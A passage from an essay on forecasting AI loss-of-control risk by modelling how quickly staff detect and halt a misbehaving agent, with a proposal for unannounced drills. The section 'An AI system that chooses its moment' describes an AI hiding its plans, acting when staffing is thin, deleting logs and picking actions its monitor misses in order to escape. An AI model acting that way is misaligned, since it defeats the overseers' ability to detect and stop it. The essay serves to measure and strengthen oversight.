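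A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* raised a version of this objection with SaferAI, arguing that cyberattacks and loss of control are very different from nuclear accidents. SaferAI agreed about loss of control but was less sure about cyberattacks. The reader also guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than building a model.

Forecasters should take this criticism seriously, because multiplying many uncertain estimates doesn't make them reliable. But an expert who gives a single probability that humans lose control makes the same assumptions about delay and error without showing them. With a model, two experts who disagree can check whether they differ on how fast humans respond or how fast harm occurs. The method transfers from other industries better than the numbers do. A forecaster might start with the spread from nuclear industry data, but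 should widen it and replace it as soon as better data exist.

### An AI system that chooses its moment

An AI system might wait to act until its operators aren't watching, unlike geese, sensors and storage tanks. *Can we just pull the plug?* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) argues that an AI smarter than people would have strong reasons to hide its plans until people could no longer respond. By the time its operators noticed an escape attempt, the AI could already be running elsewhere.

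In the staffing example, an average of 25% of responses came too late because incidents were equally common in both halves. If an AI system acted only when the company was poorly staffed, 39% of responses would come too late, even though the staff were no slower than before. The system could also delay diagnosis by deleting logs, as Agent-4 does in the AI Futures Project's scenario, or choose one of the actions that the monitor never catches.

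A distribution of response delays based on accidents can't describe the risk from systems that might plan around their overseers. For these systems, a forecaster should report both the average failure rate and the rate under the worst conditions the system could recognise. Companies can also make those conditions harder to recognise, for example by hiding staff rotas and monitoring rules from the agents they supervise.

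This objection goes too far if it is taken to mean that response time never matters. Many systems may hide imperfectly or make mistakes, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, and how often people then succeed still depends on how quickly they respond. If a system hides perfectly until it has already succeeded, people have no time to respond, and no improvement in their response would help.

### What unannounced drills could measure

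Companies could replace several invented inputs with measurements from unannounced drills. A harmless test agent would break a rule at a random time, and nobody on the response team would know it was a test.

| Input | What a drill could record |
|---|---|
| Detection | Time from the first broken rule until an alert reaches a person |
| Diagnosis and decision | Time from that alert until someone orders a halt |
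| Execution | Time from the order until every copy of the agent has stopped |
| No response | Share of drills in which nobody acts before a set deadline |
| Wrong response | Share in which staff dismiss the alert or stop the wrong system |
| False alarms | Share of unusual but permitted activity that staff halt |

Drills can't measure the time to harm because the test agent does no harm. Researchers would have to estimate it from real incidents or from tests in a sealed copy of the company's systems. Researchers also learn little from a simple test agent about how staff would cope with one that hides. Companies can test this by hiring people to play the hiding agent. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

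A company should include drills in which nobody responds in its data on response times. If a drill ends after 72 hours without a response, the analyst knows only that a response would have taken longer than that, and standard statistical methods can use this information. Leaving those drills out would make the staff look faster than they are, just as leaving out drivers who never take over the wheel makes takeovers look faster than they are.

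Even a modest number of drills would be useful. If response times vary as much as in the example, 20 drills with a typical response of 24 hours would give a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 41 hours for the true median. If the other inputs were known, the chance of a late response would be between 13% and 35%. With 80 drills, that range would narrow to 17% to 28%.
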